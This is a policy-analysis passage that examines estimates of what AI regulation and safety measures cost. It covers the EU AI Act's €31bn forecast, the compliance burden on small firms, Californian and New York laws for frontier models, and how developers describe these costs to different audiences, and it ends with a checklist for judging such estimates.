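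The managers' best remaining argument is that customers will leave for good. Suppose the monitor slows the company's agents and this sends 1% of sales to rivals. If those customers come back after 90 days, the company loses about $100m in profit. If they never come back, it loses about $410m every year, which is worth $4.1bn today at an interest rate of 10%. The permanent loss is about 40 times the temporary one, so a small change in how many customers return can matter more than the price of the monitor. The company's sales records from earlier delays and outages would show how many customers came back.

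### The €31bn forecast

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school or screens job applicants. Mueller (2021) claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy €31bn over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry US think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

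The Center took its numbers from a study that the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels research institute, and two consultancies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that each of the law's five main requirements would create and used standard German government tables to estimate how long each would take.

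| Requirement | Yearly cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total of €29,277 is about 17% of €170,000. To estimate the cost to the whole economy, Renda and colleagues divided forecasts of AI investment by €170,000 and multiplied the resulting number of systems by €29,277. Their higher forecast put EU investment at €182bn from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31bn.

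That is almost certainly how the Center got its figure. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) gives the same explanation and points out two mistakes. The first is overlooking that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total (the Commission's range was 5% to 15%). The second is overlooking that few companies would bear the full 17%, because most already do some of the required work. For example, a company that sells software has to check that it is accurate even if no law requires it.

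The study's yearly tables make it possible to see how much each assumption changes the five-year total.

| Assumptions for the EU, 2021–25 | Total |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no allowance for usual practice | €31.3bn |
| The same, with the study's lower forecast of investment | €13.6bn |
| All AI systems, minus usual practice | €24.2bn |
| 35% of systems, minus usual practice | €8.5bn |
| 10% of systems, minus usual practice | €2.4bn |
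| 10% of systems, minus usual practice, plus the cost of official checks | €4.4bn |

The share of systems the law covers affects the estimated cost most. Subtracting the cost of usual practice lowers the total by less than a quarter, but counting 10% of systems instead of all of them divides it by ten. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Mueller making the same point, that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

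Mueller stood by the €31bn estimate. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen its 10% figure arbitrarily and that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS had already replied to the second point by explaining that the law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it would apply to software that assesses students or controls admission, but not to all the software a school uses.

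Even if Mueller is right that 35% of AI investment goes into high-risk systems, the cost comes to €8.5bn after subtracting the cost of usual practice, or about €15.5bn with official checks included. Reaching his €31bn total with those checks included would require a share of about 70%.

But his criticism of the 10% is fair. Renda and colleagues wrote that the actual proportion was unknown and would depend on the definition of high risk. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, argue that the draft law defined AI so broadly that a school would have to meet the high-risk requirements for a spreadsheet macro that checks whether applicants live in its catchment area. If regulators read the law that way, the share would be well above 10%.

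The allowance for usual practice is also mostly assumption. Renda and colleagues ranked industries by how intensively they use data, assumed that the best-prepared industry would save half the cost, and let the others catch up by set percentages each year. They didn't measure what any company was already doing. Mueller asked why the law is needed if companies do this work anyway. A Commission official answered that people's safety and rights can't depend on companies' good will. That is a reason to have the law, and it also implies that some companies aren't doing the work and would have to pay for it.

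The study's estimate could also be too low. It leaves out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants. It also describes the €29,277 as an annual cost but, each year, counts it only for the systems that year's investment would pay for. If every system kept costing that much each year until 2025, the five-year total for 10% of systems, with no allowance for usual practice, would rise from €3.1bn to €7.2bn.

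Much of the compliance work is the same for a small system as for a large one, but both sides treated the 17% as if it applied to systems of any size. If a system cost €1.7m to develop and the compliance work stayed the same, the share would be 1.7%.

### The small company and the €400,000

The Center also claimed that a small business could face compliance costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its annual profit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the 40% figure and showed that it assumes a company with a turnover of €10m and a profit margin of 10%, which earns €1m a year (Voss, 2022).

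CEPS thinks the Center added the study's highest price for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 a year for maintaining it. Such a system is a set of written procedures for controlling how a company develops and checks its products. The company sets it up only once, and spreading that cost over five years brings the total to about €137,000 a year, or 14% of the profit.

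The Commission, by contrast, understated the cost when its official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies already have a quality management system and so would have no additional costs. The study the Commission had paid for estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €159,000 to €202,000 on upgrading and maintaining an existing system and bringing one AI product to market. That is 16–20% of a €1m profit, so the 40% figure was too high, but the claim that the cost would matter to small companies was right.

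Haataja and Bryson, two researchers who reviewed the figures at the time, criticised the Commission's analysis as well as commenting on the Center's.

### What has happened since

Nobody can yet say which forecast was closer. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but it entered into force in August 2024, and most of the duties for high-risk systems still did not apply when the five years ended. According to the accounting firm EY, those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies have spent money preparing, but the cost of complying can't be measured until the rules apply.

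The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimated that its proposed amendments to the law would save between €297m and €433m. This is also a forecast, and it covers only the savings from the amendments. The proposal warned that late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities could raise compliance costs significantly. Neither the Center nor CEPS had allowed for these delays.

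Old cost estimates are still in use. Five years after the original forecast, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. She directs DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association that puts the cost of the Act at €3.3bn a year. In the CEPS study, €3.3bn is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, and the figure for the EU is €726m. If DIGITALEUROPE took its number from that study, it is more than four times too high for Europe.

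Bonefeld-Dahl also writes that a company with 50 workers would have initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. She cites a German study for the higher initial figure, and her footnote lists €300,000 of annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, so half of the higher "initial" figure seems to be a yearly cost.

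Her best evidence is a project that a manufacturer abandoned after looking at the AI Act's requirements. Animals kept setting off the company's safety barriers at night and stopping production, so it had developed a camera that could tell animals from people. A count of compliance spending would not include the loss of this camera. UK government research similarly criticises the CEPS study for calculating only the cost of compliance and leaving out effects such as higher prices for consumers and uncertainty in the market.

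A case like this can show how much the company expected the rules to cost. Suppose the camera system cost €170,000 and would have saved €250,000 in lost production. Giving up that €80,000 gain makes sense only if the company expected compliance to cost more than €80,000, which is nearly three times the €29,277 in the CEPS study. Even if it overestimated the cost, the project was still lost.

Barczentewicz and Mueller argue that the loss of new companies and products will vastly outweigh the cost of compliance. They may be right, since that was the larger effect in the study of European privacy law and mobile apps. But their argument doesn't support the €31bn figure, which is a total for compliance and contains no estimate of lost products. The two costs also move in opposite directions. If companies avoid building high-risk systems, compliance costs fall but Europe loses more products.

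### Laws for the largest AI models

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply mostly to ordinary software. American states have written laws for the largest AI models, and claims about the cost of those laws have been much vaguer.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100m to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. In August 2024, OpenAI told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that it would require large developers to do testing they had already promised, and that it would apply to any company doing business in California, even if the company moved away. Anthropic, which would also have had to comply, wrote to the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed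 its costs. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

Wiener's answer about moving is a good one, because a developer could escape the law only by giving up its Californian customers, which would probably cost far more than writing a safety plan. His other answer is about the baseline. If developers would have done the testing anyway, the law adds only the cost of documenting it and of being liable for mistakes. But a company that has promised to test can change its mind, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, and a law takes that option away. OpenAI may have objected more to losing that option than to the cost of the tests.

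The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of rules for large models. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, studied the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models, the toughest version under negotiation at the time. It measured a model's size by the number of calculations used to train it.

| Size of model | Investment to build it | Extra cost of the rules | Share |
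|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | €61m | €0.8m | 1.34% |
| GPT-4 | €457m | €1.0m | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ calculations | €1,993m | €1.4m | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, the €0.8m consists of €362,500 for five extra staff for three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documents and a quality management system. The staff work longer on larger models, but the paperwork costs the same, so the share falls as models grow.

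The Future Society calls these estimates conservative because it assumed San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed one. But the estimates cover only the evaluations and paperwork. The draft also required developers to *achieve* appropriate levels of safety and predictability, which The Future Society assumed they would mostly do anyway. The estimates exclude the cost of repairing any serious fault a test found.

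The percentages are also low because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips in the investment, although a developer can use them again for later models. The hardware accounts for about €413m of GPT-4's €457m. If training GPT-4 used up only a tenth of the hardware's useful life, the investment would fall to about €85m, and the same €1.0m would be 1.2% of it, which is more than five times the published share but still small.

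The Future Society's figures give a total cost of about €14m for a company that releases ten of the largest models in a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's $16.8bn revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, places its most extensive requirements on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the €1.4m cost for one model would be about 0.3% of annual revenue.

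SB 53 requires these developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both should cost less than the European draft, which added outside evaluations. SB 53 limits fines to $1m for each violation, which gives a rough ceiling on the cost. A developer that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than spend $100m to comply. But developers also want to avoid repeated fines and bad publicity, so they would spend somewhat more than the fine to comply.

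Outside audits, which Illinois' SB 315 requires, would add auditors' fees and staff time. The Future Society's highest price for an outside evaluation is about €410,000. An audit costing a hundred times as much, €41m, would still be about 0.1% of the invented company's annual sales.

The timing of an audit could matter far more than the fee. The invented company loses about $21m in profit for every day it launches later than its rivals, so a delay of two or three days would cost it more than the €41m audit. An annual review of the company's records delays nothing, but an auditor who must approve each model before launch might delay the launch. Anyone who claims that an audit law would be ruinous should be able to say how many days it would add to a launch.

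### The same company and different audiences

Companies talk about the cost of safety to people who want to hear different things.

| Audience | What the company may want them to think | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | The rule is too expensive | DIGITALEUROPE's use of the €31bn figure during talks on postponing the AI Act |
| The public | The company makes sacrifices for safety | OpenAI's statement about "great cost and delays to frontier research" |
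| Customers | Safety won't raise prices or slow the next product | OpenAI's assurance that it would not pass on the cost of internal monitoring |
| Investors | The business will keep growing | Anthropic's prospectus, which names safety delays as a risk but puts no price on them |

Different statements about a cost don't prove that a company has lied. A halt can matter a great deal to researchers who lose two weeks of work and little to shareholders. OpenAI did not say what it was comparing the cost with. If the pause tied up about $190m of compute, that was 0.4% of the company's planned compute spending for 2026, but the lost research could have been worth several times more than that compute. "Great cost" could describe either amount, so the statement is evidence that OpenAI wanted people to know it had given something up, but weak evidence of how much.

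Anthropic described the delay to its pre-training twice within five weeks, as more than a month in the prospectus and as no less than six weeks in Amodei's public essay. The two lengths are compatible, and the company had a reason to make the delay sound short in the prospectus and long in the essay. The most reliable conclusion is therefore the one both accounts support, that Anthropic planned to start at least a month later.

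A company's claim about what a safety measure costs deserves more trust in a prospectus than in a blog post. In the US, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a false statement or an important omission in the company's registration document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Investors generally do have to prove this when they sue over a misleading blog post.

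The same liability makes the warnings in a prospectus less useful as estimates, because a company can't easily get into trouble for warning about too much. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business, including a disaster too large for the insurance industry to cover. A sentence saying that a safety measure "could" reduce revenue may refer to a loss of $1m or $1bn.

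Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the US government over military uses of Claude could damage its reputation however the court case ends, and that customers might delay buying, decide not to buy or ask for extra protection in their contracts. This explains how refusing some uses can cost money, but to estimate how much, an analyst would need to know how many customers did each of those things. For example, if customers who account for 2% of the invented company's sales delayed buying for three months, the company would have about $275m less revenue in that period, some of which it would get back later.

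The absence of a figure is also weak evidence. If a safety measure had already cost Anthropic a large share of its revenue, omitting that would have been legally dangerous. So the past costs of its safety measures were probably too small to change an investor's decision, or the company couldn't separate them from everything else that affected sales.

Statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interest, such as when a company tells legislators that a rule is affordable or tells investors that a safety measure was expensive. Anthropic's letter about SB 1047 is an example of the first kind, although a company that markets itself as careful may also gain from a law that makes its rivals more careful.

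Critics and governments also have interests, so their calculations need the same checks as a company's. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and found tiny costs, and the Commission defended its own proposal.

### A checklist

The questions below are in order, with the ones most likely to settle the matter quickly at the start.

1. What exactly is the measure, and what would the developer do without it?
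2. What does the figure cover? Check the years, the countries, the number of companies or systems, and whether the costs are one-off or yearly.
3. Can someone else calculate it from its parts, and which assumption changes the result most?
4. Does it count anything twice or leave out a large cost, especially a delay to a launch?
5. How does it compare with the developer's sales, cash and recent spending?
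6. Is there a cheaper version that gives about the same protection?
7. Would rivals bear the cost too, and would lost customers come back?
8. Who made the estimate, and what have they told other audiences?

The €31bn forecast fails the second question because it covers all AI systems, while the law's main duties apply to only some of them. Answering the remaining questions could still show that the law is expensive, but it wouldn't correct that figure.

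Dean Ball's claim that every week of delay uses up time a developer needs to earn back a model's cost is harder to judge.

The measure was the government's order keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, and the baseline was a normal launch. Ball gave no amount, so this estimate uses the invented company's numbers. Its new model brings in about $22.5m a day in extra profit. One week of delay would cost about $158m, a seventh of what the model can earn in a seven-week window. That is a large loss for the model but only 0.3% of the company's annual sales. The figure leaves out customers who move to a rival during the delay and stay there, so the true loss could be higher.

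It might be cheaper for the company to release the model first to customers it had vetted. If they accounted for 40% of the extra profit, a week's delay for everyone else would cost about $95m instead of $158m. Ball's claim is strongest on the question about rivals, because the order applied to only one company and the others could keep selling. The claim is mixed on permanence, because a developer can't get back a lost week in a short window, but customers who went back to an older model can move to the new one when it returns.

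Ball was making a public argument about policy, and he had no duty to investors to be exact. His claim about how much of a model's profit a week's delay can remove is plausible, but it doesn't show that a developer can't afford the delay, unless the developer expects so many delays that training the next model would be unprofitable.

He made another argument, which Willison also quotes, that implies a much higher cost. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services almost anywhere in the world, he wrote, and nobody would build them to serve only the 100 or so companies that the government might approve. Suppose such a limit applied to the invented company's new model for a year, and the approved customers accounted for 40% of the $30m a day in extra sales. The company would lose $18m a day, or about $6.6bn over the year, which is 12% of its sales. That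 is the cost of restricting who can buy a model, so quoting it as an argument against a few weeks of testing gets the first question wrong.

### When to believe a high estimate

High estimates are most believable when the cost is fixed and the company is small. A quality management system that costs €330,000 to set up is a heavy burden for a business that earns €1m a year, but almost nothing for a developer with billions in revenue.

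For a large developer, a high cost estimate is most believable when a finished model is waiting, a rival is about to launch, and the measure must be completed before the model's release. The cost is also likely to be high if the rule takes effect at once, leaving engineers no time to find a cheaper method, or if regulators keep changing it during the work, as they did with American nuclear plants.

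A company's cost estimate is more credible if the company made it before it had a reason to exaggerate. For example, a budget that engineers wrote while they still expected to adopt the measure is better evidence than one the company prepared for a hearing. A reviewer should still ask when the engineers last updated the budget.

The company's spending is better evidence of what a safety measure costs than its statements are. If it says that stronger security will cost $500m and then signs contracts for $450m, the estimate was probably honest. If it says that a rule it opposes will cost $500m and later complies for $40m, people should be more sceptical of its next estimate, once they have checked that it did comply.
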